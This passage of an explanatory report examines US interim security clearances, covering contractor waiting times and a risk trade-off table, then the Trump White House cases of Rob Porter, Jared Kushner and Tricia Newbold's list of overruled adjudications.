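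The 165 failures come to only about 0.2 per cent of the 80,000 people who received an interim. This figure is rough because the two numbers describe different groups. Many of the 165 must have received their interims in earlier years, and most of the 80,000 had probably not yet had a final decision. People who changed jobs before their investigation finished may not appear among the refusals.

The department's written answers suggest one way that someone convicted of murder could still pass a fingerprint check. Many local jurisdictions do not send their criminal records to state repositories or to the national law enforcement network, and old fingerprints scanned from paper may be too poor to use. A conviction could therefore go unnoticed until an investigator asked the county that held the record. Payne may also have been including people whom the police suspected but no court had convicted.

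There seems to be no public count of contractors' interim clearances for any later year. At a March 2026 meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and contractors discuss these rules, a participant asked whether DCSA would begin reporting how many applicants it rejects. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) list the question as awaiting the agency's response.

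### The case for interim clearances

Contractors defend interims mainly by pointing to the risks of working without them. Jane Chappell of Raytheon, a large arms manufacturer, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that, given the backlog, the risk of not using them, and of failing to perform the mission, was very high. Kevin Phillips, the chief executive of ManTech, said his company had relied on them throughout its fifty years. It had about 150 people on interims at the time, mostly at the Secret level, and the process had found fewer than one person a year unfit for security work.

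ManTech profits from getting people to work sooner, and one company's record cannot represent the whole industry, but the government's figures are consistent with ManTech's. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. His office also reviews the documents that give the government's reasons for refusing or revoking a clearance. Over the previous year it had rejected 90 of 1,024 as factually or legally inaccurate, so some of the people whom security officials want to exclude should not be excluded.

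David Berteau, who then led the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade association, told the Senate hearing that nobody documents the harm done when the government keeps the right person waiting for a clearance, although people do count the harm done when it clears the wrong one. He gave the example of a cybersecurity graduate who has to put a career on hold without pay while their skills go out of date. A large company might find the graduate some unclassified work, but a small one often cannot afford to.

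Hardly anyone measures the cost of clearance delays to contractors, but one figure from a single administrative step in one military department gives an idea of the scale. The Department of the Air Force has run a pilot that sped up the last step before contractors' staff get access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). A Defense Department official told the 2026 NISPPAC meeting that the pilot had cut processing times by 60 to 80 per cent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

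### Waiting times in 2025–2026

Waits are much shorter than in 2018, but the published figures are hard to compare. In the last quarter of 2025, contractors' staff waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). These figures, like the 380 days for 2017, covered the fastest 90 per cent of cases. DCSA then switched to averaging all cases, and at the NISPPAC meeting on 2 September 2026 it reported 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. ClearanceJobs cautions that the change in method accounts for some of the increase.

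For interim clearances, the breakdown by stage matters more than the total wait. An average Top Secret case took 20 days to open, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. The same stages took 21, 59 and 117 days for a Secret case. Adjudication, the final stage, used to be short but now takes up more than half the wait at both levels. Donna McLeod of DCSA explained at the March meeting that the agency had worked through its backlog of investigations and the completed files had all gone to the adjudicators, who were behind by 3,000 Tier 5 cases and 9,000 of the less thorough Tier 3 cases.

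For much of the wait, the government already has the results of an interim holder's investigation, but no adjudicator has made a final judgement on them. An official can withdraw the interim clearance immediately if the file contains something serious, but only if somebody has read it. DCSA said in March that it was trying to close new cases that raised no concerns quickly. This should shorten the average wait, but it would do less for the difficult cases, which are the ones where delay is risky.

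DCSA's inventory of investigations is also growing again. It fell to 98,000 in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That is far below the 710,000 of 2018, though the older count also included reinvestigations. Part of the increase comes from continuous vetting, which checks clearance holders against criminal and other records all the time instead of every five years. Each alert that officials cannot resolve from the records needs an investigator, and these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors complained at the September meeting that unresolved alerts were stopping some cleared employees from moving to new posts, ExecutiveGov reported.

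Starting work before vetting ends is also normal outside the defence industry. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of federal workers and contractors who go through vetting start work on a preliminary decision. The figure includes ordinary government jobs, so many of these people will never see classified information. Only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

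### Shorter waits or stricter first checks

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100,000 people hold interim clearances, that 1 per cent of them will eventually fail vetting, and that everybody waits eight months for a decision. The government gains 792,000 person-months of useful work from the 99,000 people who pass, and risks 8,000 person-months of access by the 1,000 who fail.

Eight months is about the current wait for a Top Secret clearance. It is also close to the average of roughly nine months implied by Payne's 2018 figures of 58,000 current holders and 80,000 new interims a year. The 1 per cent failure rate is probably too high, since his figures suggested a rate closer to 0.2 per cent, which would reduce the 8,000 to 1,600. The example also assumes that people who fail keep their access until the end of the wait, but officials usually withdraw it once they find a problem.

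The government could halve the wait. It could also tighten the first check. Assume that a stricter check catches half of the people who would fail, but also delays 5 per cent of those who would pass.

| | Person-months of access by people who fail | Person-months of useful work by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-month wait | 8,000 | 792,000 |
| Four-month wait | 4,000 | 396,000 |
| Eight-month wait, stricter first check | 4,000 | 752,400 |
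| Four-month wait, stricter first check | 2,000 | 376,200 |

Halving the wait would eliminate 4,000 months of access by people who should not have had it. No legitimate work would be lost, because the people who would have worked 396,000 months on interim clearances would work them on final clearances instead. This is the arithmetic behind Payne's plea for faster investigations.

The stricter check prevents the same 4,000 months of risky access, but it leaves 4,950 honest people idle for eight months each. That is 39,600 months of useful work lost, or about ten for each month of risky access prevented. If the check held up only 1 per cent of honest applicants, the ratio would fall to about two to one. The case for a stricter check therefore depends mostly on how often it holds up honest applicants.

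An agency could soften this by offering early access to applicants who agree to an extra check in the first week, either an interview or a review of their bank records. The check could find some of what applicants leave off the form, and it would let honest people explain a complicated history. But it would also need investigators, and taking them off full investigations would make everyone wait longer and undo some of the benefit.

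These totals don't measure damage. The table gives a month of access the same weight whether it belongs to a mechanic who tightens bolts on an F-35 fighter or a systems administrator who can copy a whole network. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out in 2018 that people used to worry about somebody passing on pages from a report, but an insider can now walk out with a hard drive. The 1,000 people who fail in the example might do no harm in their combined 8,000 months of access, or one of them might do as much damage as Fuchs did.

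A shorter wait offers little protection against the one interim holder who intends to copy classified material, because the copying may take only an afternoon. It is probably over by the time an adjudicator reaches the case, whether in the fourth month or the eighth. Checks in the first week, or limits on what interim holders can open, might stop that person.

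## The White House, 2017–2018: a year on interim clearances

Most contractors with interim clearances work at the Secret level, but in President Trump's first year dozens of his aides held them at the Top Secret level or above, and some kept them for more than a year. One was Rob Porter, the staff secretary, who handled the papers that went to the president. Porter resigned on 7 February 2018 after news outlets reported that two former wives had accused him of abuse, which he has denied. The FBI had first sent the White House unfavourable information about him eleven months earlier.

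### What the FBI told the White House about Rob Porter

Porter started on 20 January 2017, the day Trump took office, and worked on an interim TS/SCI clearance. That month he warned the White House that his background check might run into problems, according to CBS News' *John Kelly orders changes to the White House security clearance process*. TheJournal.ie reported that the FBI, which investigates White House staff, interviewed both of his former wives during 2017.

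On 13 February 2018, six days after Porter resigned, FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the FBI had submitted a partial report in March 2017 and its completed investigation in late July. He said it provided further information in November, after a request for follow-up, and closed the file in January. Roll Call's *FBI, White House Offer Different Timelines on Porter Clearance* (2018) quotes his testimony. The FBI gave exact dates in an April 2018 letter. *Cummings Releases New FBI Letter Confirming White House Was Informed About Allegations* (2018), from House Oversight Committee Democrats, reproduces part of it. The letter uses the term "derogatory information", which officially means facts that count against a person.

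| Date | Event | Days since Porter started |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2017 | The FBI sends a partial report with derogatory information, addressed to White House Counsel Don McGahn | 42 |
| 21 July 2017 | The FBI sends its completed investigation to the White House personnel security office | 182 |
| 17 August 2017 | The security office asks for more, including new interviews with Porter, his former wives and his girlfriend at the time | 209 |
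| 1 November 2017 | The FBI sends the security office a report with additional derogatory information | 285 |
| 3 January 2018 | The FBI closes its file | 348 |
| 7 February 2018 | The FBI sends the security office new information; Porter resigns | 383 |

(The letter as printed dates the closing of the file to January 2017, an obvious slip for 2018.)

The letter describes four deliveries of information and uses the word "derogatory" for two of them, in March and November. Trey Gowdy, the committee's Republican chairman, correctly said that the FBI had told the White House "three times in 2017 and once more in 2018". The House Democrats incorrectly counted five updates with derogatory information in this record.

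Neither Wray nor the letter disclosed what the March report contained, so it may not have mentioned abuse. In April 2018 a White House official suggested that McGahn had not read the report, according to infonews.ca. But other officials told the Associated Press that McGahn had heard at least some of the accusations on at least four occasions, beginning in January 2017. *Kelly overhauls White House security clearance process after abuse allegations* (Lemire, 2018) adds that one of Porter's former girlfriends telephoned McGahn in November to describe abuse. If those officials were right, McGahn knew of at least some of the accusations even if he never read the report.

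By 17 August the security office must have known that the concern involved Porter's former wives, because it asked the FBI to interview them again. The request was reasonable, since Porter disputed the accusations and a careful adjudicator would want to hear from everyone again before deciding. But the office could have withdrawn his access while it waited, because the federal rules on temporary eligibility let an agency do so at any time on the basis of unfavourable information.

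Trump announced General John Kelly's appointment as chief of staff on 28 July 2017, a week after the FBI sent its completed investigation. An official told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that McGahn told Kelly in autumn 2017 of a concern about information involving Porter's former wives, and that Kelly was surprised to hear Porter had been married. Kelly said he first learned in November that something was wrong with the clearance, and learned of the abuse claims only from the press on 6 February 2018. Both accounts could be true if McGahn kept the details vague, but Kelly could still have asked what the investigators had found.

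The White House's public account changed within a day. On 12 February Sarah Sanders, the press secretary, said the White House had not received any specific papers about the completion of the background check. After Wray testified, she said that career officials in the security office had received what they considered the final report in November but had not yet made a recommendation. The Washington Examiner's *White House prohibited new interim security clearances last year* quotes her second statement, which fits the FBI's dates. Her first statement is hard to reconcile with those dates unless the security office is considered separate from the White House.

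Porter's access continued because nobody ended it, and nobody seems to have decided that he should keep it. No adjudicator had refused him, so his clearance remained interim and there was no refusal to override. Nobody had to sign an order, as Groves did for Oppenheimer.

Security experts worried that someone could blackmail Porter over the domestic abuse allegations against him. If White House officials had known everything, a blackmailer could not have threatened to tell his employer, but could still have threatened to tell the public. When the public did find out, Porter lost his job within a day or so.

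### More than 130 staff without final clearances

Many officials besides Porter lacked permanent clearances. Salon (2018) reported that NBC News had obtained internal documents showing that more than 130 political appointees in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff and bodies such as the National Security Council, had no permanent clearance in November 2017. Of these, 47 reported directly to Trump. A US official similarly told CNN (2018) that more than 100 people were on interim clearances that month. At least two dozen had started on the first day of the administration, and some had jobs that consist largely of reading classified information, including the National Security Council's senior director for international cybersecurity.

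Some of these people had already been vetted. McGahn and Sanders, for example, had permanent Top Secret clearances and were waiting only for SCI access. Kushner and his wife Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had interim access to both Top Secret and SCI material.

A former administration official told CNN that people with full clearances had to be careful about what they shared with colleagues who had only interim ones.

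On 7 November, six days after the FBI's second derogatory report on Porter, the White House personnel security office told budget officials by email that it would issue no more interim clearances and would reject pending requests, without giving a reason. Politico obtained the email, and Talking Points Memo's *White House Banned New Interim Security Clearances In November* notes that people who already had interim clearances could keep using them. Kelly later said he had ordered a stop in September, with exceptions he approved himself.

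A newcomer with nothing against them could not start on an interim clearance, while Porter, with two derogatory reports on file, kept his. This was probably because turning away a newcomer leaves a job unfilled for longer, but cutting off a staff secretary stops work that the president depends on every day. Groves faced the same difficulty with Oppenheimer, who had already been running Los Alamos for five months.

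### Kelly's memo of 16 February 2018

Nine days after Porter resigned, Kelly sent McGahn and the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, a five-page memo titled "Improvements to the clearance process". He wrote that the White House "must" do better, and he set new rules.

Kelly started with the longest-pending cases. From 23 February he would discontinue interim clearances at the Top Secret and SCI levels for anyone whose investigation or adjudication had been pending since 1 June 2017 or earlier, which by then would be at least 267 days.

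Any new interim clearance would last 180 days. Kelly allowed one 90-day extension if the investigation had found no significant derogatory information, so an interim clearance could last at most 270 days, almost exactly the limit he had just applied to existing holders. Federal Times (2018) compared the June cut-off with a Government Accountability Office figure of 208 days for the average Top Secret clearance. An average case would therefore need the extension, and a slow one would outlast the extension too.

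Executive Order 12968 had not set time limits like these, but Intelligence Community Directive 704 already capped interim access to SCI at one year. Kushner had exceeded that cap by February 2018, though it is unclear whether the White House considered itself bound by the directive.

Kelly also set a goal for the White House to be briefed on significant derogatory information about senior staff within 48 hours of its discovery. The FBI was to deliver completed files on top officials to the White House Counsel in person, and the agent delivering them was to describe the worst findings aloud, which would make it hard for the counsel to claim later that he was unaware of them.

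Under several smaller rules, people on interim clearances could no longer see some highly classified material without Kelly's explicit approval, and the White House would get a status report on every pending case at least once a month. Officials would also write protocols for reviewing security files, and a working group would study the process across the executive branch. Kelly said he had already tightened hiring by requiring the security office to judge new staff suitable before they started work.

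The time limit would have made the most difference to Porter. If his interim clearance dated from his first day, the 180 days would have run out on 19 July 2017, two days before the FBI finished its investigation. The March report should then have blocked an extension, assuming someone judged its contents "significant", and he would have lost his access more than six months before he resigned.

The 48-hour rule would probably have done less. McGahn apparently had early warning of at least some of the accusations, and Porter stayed. According to CBS News and the Associated Press, the memo required officials to brief one another about derogatory information but did not require anyone to suspend access. The State Department was stricter about granting interim clearances. Lemire reported that if its first checks turned up anything derogatory, the employee got no interim clearance and had to wait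 for the full investigation. That rule is harsh on people whose problems turn out to be minor, but it applies whether or not their boss wants to keep them.

### Jared Kushner's downgrade

Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, was the best-known person to lose access under the memo. He joined the White House in January 2017, and his interim TS/SCI clearance let him read the president's daily brief, a summary of intelligence prepared for Trump. His responsibilities included Middle East peace and trade talks with Mexico. He did not want to give up his access, according to the headline of Inlander's *Kushner Resists Losing Access as Kelly Tackles Security Clearance Issues*.

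Trump had the power to give Kushner a clearance himself, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Kushner loses highest-level security clearance* pointed out, but he said publicly that he would leave the decision to Kelly, and he did. On 23 February, staff on interim clearances learned from a memo that they would lose access to the most restricted material. Four days later, news organisations reported that Kushner had been downgraded to Secret, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2018). He was one of more than 30 people who lost Top Secret access, according to BloombergQuint's *White House Said to Pull Top-Secret Clearances for Over 30 Staff* (2018).

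Kelly said he had full confidence in Kushner's ability to continue his foreign policy work, and Kushner's spokesman said the new policy would not affect that work. If so, it is hard to see why Kushner had needed SCI for thirteen months, since the 1995 order limits temporary access to the particular categories of information that the job requires. Otherwise, Kushner was now negotiating without intelligence that his job called for, and the White House was playing down the effect.

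The Washington Post reported on 27 February that officials in China, Israel, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates had privately discussed ways to manipulate Kushner by taking advantage of his complex business arrangements, financial difficulties and inexperience in foreign policy (summarised in Euronews, 2018). The report did not show that anyone had succeeded. But adjudicators look for this kind of vulnerability under the heading of foreign influence, and Kushner had read top-level intelligence for thirteen months while they had yet to reach a final decision on him.

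By May, Kushner had a final Top Secret clearance, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), but that level does not by itself include access to SCI.

### Why final clearances took so long and access continued

People close to the White House gave several explanations for the delay. Most of them explain why staff had no final clearance, but they do less to explain why people like Porter could keep reading classified information in the meantime.

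Kushner's side blamed slow vetting. His lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said such delays were not uncommon in a new administration and that a dozen or more people at Kushner's level were in the same position. A new president does bring in many people at once. The national backlog of more than 700,000 investigations supports this argument less than it appears to, because a separate bureau handled those cases, while the FBI investigated White House staff.

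The FBI had Porter's case for at most 258 of the 383 days he worked at the White House, counting the first investigation and the follow-up. The White House security office had it for the rest, at least 125 days. The FBI thus accounted for up to about two thirds of the wait, and faster work would have brought a decision sooner. But the FBI sent its first warning after six weeks, so slow investigation cannot explain why his access lasted another eleven months.

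Kushner's complicated background better explains his delay. A source familiar with the White House process told CNN (2018) that "they do the easy ones first", meaning mostly young people without much foreign travel or many foreign contacts. Kushner at first left numerous foreign meetings off his clearance forms, as Courthouse News reported, and he repeatedly updated his separate financial disclosures over the year. Each correction would have given investigators more to check. His spokesman said nobody had raised concerns about his application.

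Wealth and foreign business ties do not fully explain the delays, however. Gary Cohn, the chief economic adviser and a former president of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had a full clearance by November 2017. So did the senior aides Kellyanne Conway, Hope Hicks and Stephen Miller.

Others saw inexperience and disorganisation. Brookings attributed the failure over Porter to "a lack of regular order". Kelly's memo gives this some support, because he ordered written protocols for reviewing security files and a review of the security office's structure and resources, which suggests that they were not both in good shape. Trump officials complained that the office had not passed on what it knew about Porter, and the July and November reports went to the office, not to McGahn. But Sanders described its staff as career officials, so they were probably not novices. Any inexperience was more likely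 among the political appointees above them, and the March report went to one of them by name.

The last explanation is that the White House did not want to lose people it needed. Lemire reported that Kelly, with Porter's help, had brought some stability to a White House often rattled by an unpredictable president. Even after McGahn told Kelly about the concern, Porter's role kept growing, and officials considered him for deputy chief of staff. When the accusations became public, Kelly at first issued a statement praising Porter's integrity. The decision to stop granting new interim clearances but keep existing ones also fits a reluctance to disrupt ongoing work.

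This evidence is circumstantial. Kelly may have valued Porter and also failed, through inattention, to understand how serious the accusations were. Groves gave his reason in writing, that Oppenheimer was essential, but no comparable statement about Porter has come to light. The February memo is also evidence against the idea that useful people were protected, since Kelly applied it to the president's son-in-law. By then, though, the scandal had put Kelly's job at risk, and leaving the old interim clearances in place would have hurt him too.

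### The SECRET Act and the missing report

Congress tried to find out how the White House cleared its staff. The *Securely Expediting Clearances Through Reporting Transparency Act of 2018* (SECRET Act), which Trump signed on 22 May 2018, ordered two reports that bear on interim clearances. The House had first passed the bill in July 2017, before anyone outside the White House was asking about Porter.

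Section 3 dealt with the national backlog. It required the National Background Investigations Bureau, which handled most federal investigations, to report to Congress every quarter for five years. Each report had to include the number of interim clearances granted at each level, one of the figures the Government Accountability Office could not give senators that March. It is unclear whether the bureau delivered these reports.

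Section 4 required the head of the Executive Office's administrative arm to report to Congress within 90 days on how officials investigated and adjudicated clearances for the president's staff. Congress did not ask for names or for the number of people on interim clearances, so even a full report would not have shown who had kept Porter's access open.

In his signing statement, President Trump said that the act "purports to require" various reports and that the executive branch would apply it consistently with his constitutional authority over classified information (Trump 2018). He cited *Egan*, but even on a broad reading of that case, it is hard to see how describing a procedure to Congress would take away his power to decide who gets a clearance.

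The section 4 report was due on 20 August. A month later it had not arrived, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *White House Fails to Comply with Federal Law Requiring Report* (2018), and all 18 Democrats on the committee asked Gowdy for a subpoena. Although the Democrats had a partisan reason to complain, the White House's later answer supports their claim that the report had not arrived.

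Pat Cipollone (2019), by then White House Counsel, gave that answer on 25 February 2019. He argued that Kelly's memo, which his office had already given the committee, "would satisfy any reporting obligations that may exist" under section 4, and did not claim that anyone had written a new report. The memo predates the act by three months. The committee received it in March 2018, nearly three weeks after the Washington Post put it online, and Congress still passed the act. Congress had asked for an explanation of the whole clearance process, prepared in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management. The memo describes parts of that process, but Kelly wrote it to tell his colleagues what to change.

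In a letter of 4 March 2019, the White House (2019) again offered to let the committee read documents about the process and hear a briefing from the White House's chief security officer. It still refused to hand over the files of individual staff.

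## The White House, 2018–2019: refusals by career adjudicators that were reversed

Tricia Newbold, a White House adjudicator, told congressional staff in March 2019 that she had kept a list of 25 people whose clearances her superior had approved after career officials recommended refusing them. According to press reports, one of the 25 was Jared Kushner. Democrats took the list as evidence that the White House was putting national secrets at risk, while Republicans saw Newbold as an unhappy employee whose boss had disagreed with her.

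Newbold had worked in the Executive Office of the President for 18 years, under presidents of both parties. A first adjudicator read the background investigation and made a recommendation, which Newbold reviewed as adjudications manager. The director of personnel security could then accept or reverse her view. From May 2017 the director was Carl Kline, a former Pentagon employee. The decisions that Democrats called "denials" were therefore recommendations that her superiors could change.

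Staff from both parties interviewed Newbold for nine hours on Saturday 23 March. On 1 April the Democrats issued a memo about what she had said, the House Oversight Committee's *Summary of Interview with White House Whistleblower on Security Clearances* (2019), and the committee's Republicans replied the same day with *Democrats' White House Security Clearance Transcribed Interview* (2019).

### Newbold's list

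Newbold began the list in 2018. It included two serving senior White House officials, contractors, and staff from various parts of the Executive Office. The adjudicators' concerns included foreign influence, conflicts of interest, personal conduct, money, drugs and crime.

She said that "the President absolutely has the right to override and still grant the clearance," but she objected that senior officials routinely overruled refusals without explaining why they disagreed or recording the risks they were accepting. If adjudicators had listed five disqualifying concerns, she said, a reviewer who disagreed should answer all five in writing so that the next person to open the file could follow the reasoning.

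Newbold described three cases in some detail, and both memos omitted the names. She and the first adjudicator had recommended refusing a clearance to "Senior White House Official 1" over foreign influence, outside activities and personal conduct. Kline approved the official and, according to Newbold, noted only that "the activities occurred prior to Federal service." When the official later applied for a higher level of access, another agency asked Newbold how the White House had reached a favourable decision.

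The first adjudicator for "Official 2" wrote a 14-page summary of several disqualifying concerns, again including foreign influence and outside activities. Newbold told Kline that she agreed and planned to recommend refusal herself. She said he told her "do not touch" the case, and he approved the official soon afterwards.

"Official 3" held a prominent post at the National Security Council. Newbold recommended refusal, and she said that Kline asked her to change the recommendation. If she had, the file would have shown no disagreement. She declined, and wrote to him that he was free to overrule her if he used the appropriate mitigation. The refusal stood, and the official left the White House. Kline therefore did not reverse every refusal, even for someone Newbold said he was telephoning daily.

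Official 3 and another senior official had worked under interim clearances for many months before the White House denied them final ones. Newbold was not aware of any attempt to determine what they had read in that time. Her office could not have known, because it decided who should have access but did not track what they saw.

### Checks that the office stopped making

Newbold also said that Kline had dropped checks that might have found problems. Under earlier administrations, when somebody arrived with a clearance from another agency, her office still read the person's SF-86 and the old investigation, and required authorisation for credit, tax and FBI name checks. From about January 2018, a favourable decision in the previous six years was enough, and her staff could not order a new investigation or read the old one.

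Agencies often accept one another's clearances to avoid repeating work, but the receiving office may never learn of the doubts behind a decision, as happened with Fuchs. Newbold also worried about anything that had happened since a clearance was granted. She told Kline about a newcomer under an earlier administration who had an active TS/SCI clearance. The White House turned the person away after an FBI name check revealed that they were under criminal investigation. Kline answered that this was a single case out of an unknown number, and that he accepted the risk. Judging whether he was right would require knowing how often the checks had found something serious, and his answer suggests that he did not know. The White House changed the policy in June 2018, but not enough to satisfy Newbold.

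The office also stopped running credit checks before new staff started work. When Newbold objected, Kline told her that the FBI did the credit checks. She told the committee's staff that the FBI ran them only for people it was investigating, so someone who arrived with an old clearance from another agency might not get one. Kline also cited a data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax as a reason for the change, according to *Officials rejected Jared Kushner for top secret security clearance, but were overruled* (Strickler, Dilanian and colleagues, 2019), an NBC News report based mainly on two unnamed sources.

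### The Republican reply

Republican staff complained that the committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, had released "cherry-picked" excerpts from the interview. They had learned the witness's name and the topic at 3.30 p.m. the day before, too late for Republican members to take part. Cummings said the witness, Newbold, had feared Republicans would leak her identity to her bosses before she could testify, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oversight Okays Subpoena To Former White House Security Clearance Official*.

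The Republicans' excerpts were also selective, but they added facts that make the list look less alarming. Newbold had said that only four or five of the 25 cases involved "very serious reasons", and she had trouble recalling details of most of the cases. Only three of the people were senior White House staff, and one of the others was a custodian employed by the agency that manages federal buildings.

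Newbold also did not know how many of the 25 had left, received a clearance or seen classified material. Everyone who works in the Executive Office must qualify for a clearance, whether or not the job needs one, so the 25 reversals do not mean that 25 people went on to read classified material. Some press coverage missed this distinction. AP's *Trump team overruled 25 clearance denials, official says*, for instance, began by reporting her claim as being that dozens of people had received clearances.

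Republican staff compared the four or five serious cases with the roughly 5,000 people in the Executive Office and concluded that her concerns "seem overblown". Most of those 5,000 people presumably raised no concern, so a better comparison would be with the number of unfavourable recommendations that reached Kline, which neither side gave. If he reversed 25 out of 30, he was disregarding his staff, but if he reversed 25 out of 300, he agreed with them eleven times out of twelve.

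The NBC News sources said that Kline had reversed at least 30 unfavourable recommendations, and that such a reversal had happened only once in the three years before he arrived. They also said that the Trump White House attracted many people with complicated financial and personal histories. More cases of this kind would lead to more disagreements under any director, but they probably would not explain an increase from one reversal to 30. If the sources' figures are right, Kline was much more willing than his predecessors to overrule staff who advised against a clearance.

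His readiness to reverse refusals may have had nothing to do with politics. Cummings called him "politically-appointed" in a letter, but the Republicans called him a non-political federal employee, which fits with his move back to the Defense Department by 2019. They also reported that Newbold acknowledged he treated Officials 1 and 2 the same as the custodian. If so, he was lenient with people regardless of their influence.

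### Newbold's suspension

The Republicans wanted readers to weigh Newbold's testimony against her history of complaints. They mentioned a 2008 complaint about maternity leave and a promotion, as well as her objections to where Kline kept his computer and to his changing clothes in his office.

Newbold's main dispute with Kline was over access to the security files she used every day. Newbold has a rare form of dwarfism, and she said Kline moved the files out of her reach. She said the office took about two months to fix this, and that the files were out of her reach twice more in 2018. When the same thing happened in 2014, she said, a senior official ordered the files moved back the day she raised it. She filed a discrimination complaint in October 2018.

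On 30 January 2019 Crede Bailey, the White House's chief security officer, suspended her without pay for 14 days. The specific charge was that she had sent documents to other agencies in a single PDF file instead of separate ones, against a policy Kline had introduced in November. The notice accused her of "constant defiance of authority", but acknowledged that she had not been formally disciplined before in 18 years.

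Newbold filed a complaint on 12 February with the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal whistleblowers, and asked it to halt the suspension. The suspension expired two days later, and the agency did not act on the complaint. She then learned that she would no longer give a second opinion on clearance applications, which now went straight from the first adjudicator to Bailey.

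The two memos give different reasons for the alleged retaliation against Newbold. The Democrats wrote that she was punished for raising national security concerns, while the Republicans wrote that she linked her suspension to the discrimination complaint. She may have believed both. Her grievance is a good reason to be cautious about her view of Kline's motives, but it is less relevant to whether he answered his staff's concerns in writing, which someone could check in the files. She also praised several Trump officials, including John Kelly, which does not suggest hostility to the administration as a whole.

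### Carl Kline's answer

Kline followed White House orders not to appear for a deposition on 23 April 2019, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *White House Orders Former Security Director to Defy Oversight Committee Subpoena* (2019). Cummings threatened to hold him in contempt. Kline then gave the committee a private interview on 1 May with White House lawyers present.

Kline took responsibility for the decisions. CNN's *Kline takes responsibility for White House security clearance process* (2019) quotes Representative Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the committee, as saying that Kline had made every clearance decision himself: "It wasn't the President. It wasn't the White House chief of staff." According to The Hill's *Ex-White House official says he has no regrets*, which relied on Politico and its two unnamed sources, Kline admitted overruling his staff but had concluded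 that the people involved posed no security risk, and he would make every call "exactly the same way" again. Democrats on the committee replied that he had failed to document his reasons properly.

Enjeti and Manchester's *Memo* quotes a Republican summary in which Kline says he had "never been approached by anybody at the White House or outside the White House" to decide a case one way or the other. The committee could not test this denial on the cases that mattered most because, according to Cummings, the White House lawyer stopped the questioning whenever anyone mentioned Kushner or Ivanka Trump.

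Two other officials supported Kline that June. Bailey said that he had never felt or witnessed pressure to issue a clearance, that to his knowledge the president had not ordered one for any specific person, and that he had the "utmost confidence" in Kline, according to Law&Crime's *WH Security Officials*. Bailey had suspended Newbold, so he had his own decision to defend. Cory Louie, a former White House security official, also reported no undue political influence, but he had worked in the office under Trump for only two weeks.

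All this is evidence that nobody instructed Kline. It doesn't rule out subtler pressure, because the head of a White House office hardly needs to be told what the president would like for his son-in-law.

### Jared Kushner's final clearance

People familiar with the committee's evidence told the Washington Post that Newbold's "Official 1" was Kushner, in an article The County reprinted as *Kushner identified as White House official denied security clearance*. Hosenball (2019) reported for Reuters that two of the three officials were Kushner and Ivanka Trump, in *Official says White House never told him to change a security clearance*. If both reports are right, Ivanka Trump was Official 2, because Official 3 had left the White House and she had not.

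The NBC News account of Kushner's case matches what Newbold said about Official 1. A career adjudicator judged his application unfavourable because of potential foreign influence, a supervisor agreed, and Kline overruled them. The FBI had raised questions about his family's business, his foreign contacts and travel, and his meetings during the 2016 campaign. The match is only limited confirmation, because Newbold had herself spoken to NBC News, as AP noted, and the unnamed sources may have drawn on her knowledge.

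On 23 February 2018, when Kelly's new rules were about to end Kushner's interim Top Secret access, White House Counsel Don McGahn wrote Kelly a two-page memo about a specific concern he had about Kushner. Kelly had received a briefing a week earlier related to the FBI's investigation of Kushner. McGahn wrote that the information raised "serious additional concerns" about whether Kushner should keep a top clearance until somebody had investigated and resolved them. Axios' *Leaked McGahn memo reveals alarms about Kushner's security clearance* (2020) quotes the memo from a book by the reporter Michael Schmidt.

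McGahn concluded that, until he had more information, he could agree to nothing higher than an interim Secret clearance for Kushner. He had not been able to get the briefing himself, so he was relying on what Kelly told him. He acknowledged that the full investigation might still end in Kushner's favour, and that Trump could grant the clearance himself.

Citing four unnamed people, the New York Times reported on 28 February 2019 that Trump had ordered Kelly in May 2018 to give Kushner a Top Secret clearance, and that Kelly was so troubled that he wrote an internal memo saying he had been "ordered" to do it. The Times also reported that McGahn wrote a memo listing the concerns about Kushner, including some from the CIA, and recording his own advice against a Top Secret clearance. Cummings (2019) quotes these passages in a letter to the White House. According to Denver7, a television station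 that summarised the Times story, Trump gave the order the day after the counsel's office had urged him not to grant the clearance. Neither memo from May seems to have become public, and The Week's *Trump reportedly ordered John Kelly to give Jared Kushner top-secret clearance* notes that Trump's exact words to Kelly were unclear.

Four weeks before the report, the same newspaper had published an interview in which Trump was asked whether he had told Kelly or anyone else to overrule security officials. He answered, "No. I don't think I have the authority to do that." When the interviewer said that he did have the authority, Trump agreed that he had the right but said he "never thought it was necessary", and he again denied directing Kelly.

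Kushner's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said in July 2018 that Kushner had received his clearance "after a review done in the normal course by career officials", as Press Herald reported. After the Times story, Lowell's spokesman said that White House and security officials had affirmed in 2018 that there was "no pressure from anyone". He added that the new stories, "if accurate", did not change this, according to Bangor Daily News' *President ordered top clearance for Kushner despite concerns* (2019). He did not deny in that statement that Trump gave the order.

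Kline's denial and the reported order could both be true, depending on the dates. In White House personnel logs obtained by the Washington Post, someone with Kline's initials, "CLK", recorded Kushner's permanent Top Secret clearance as granted on 1 May 2018. If Trump gave his order that day, Kline may have acted on it within hours. If the order came later in May, Kline had already approved Kushner, and Trump may have been telling Kelly to stop holding the clearance back. Earlier reporting had dated the clearance to late May, which would fit a delay. The published evidence does not show whether the order or the approval came first.

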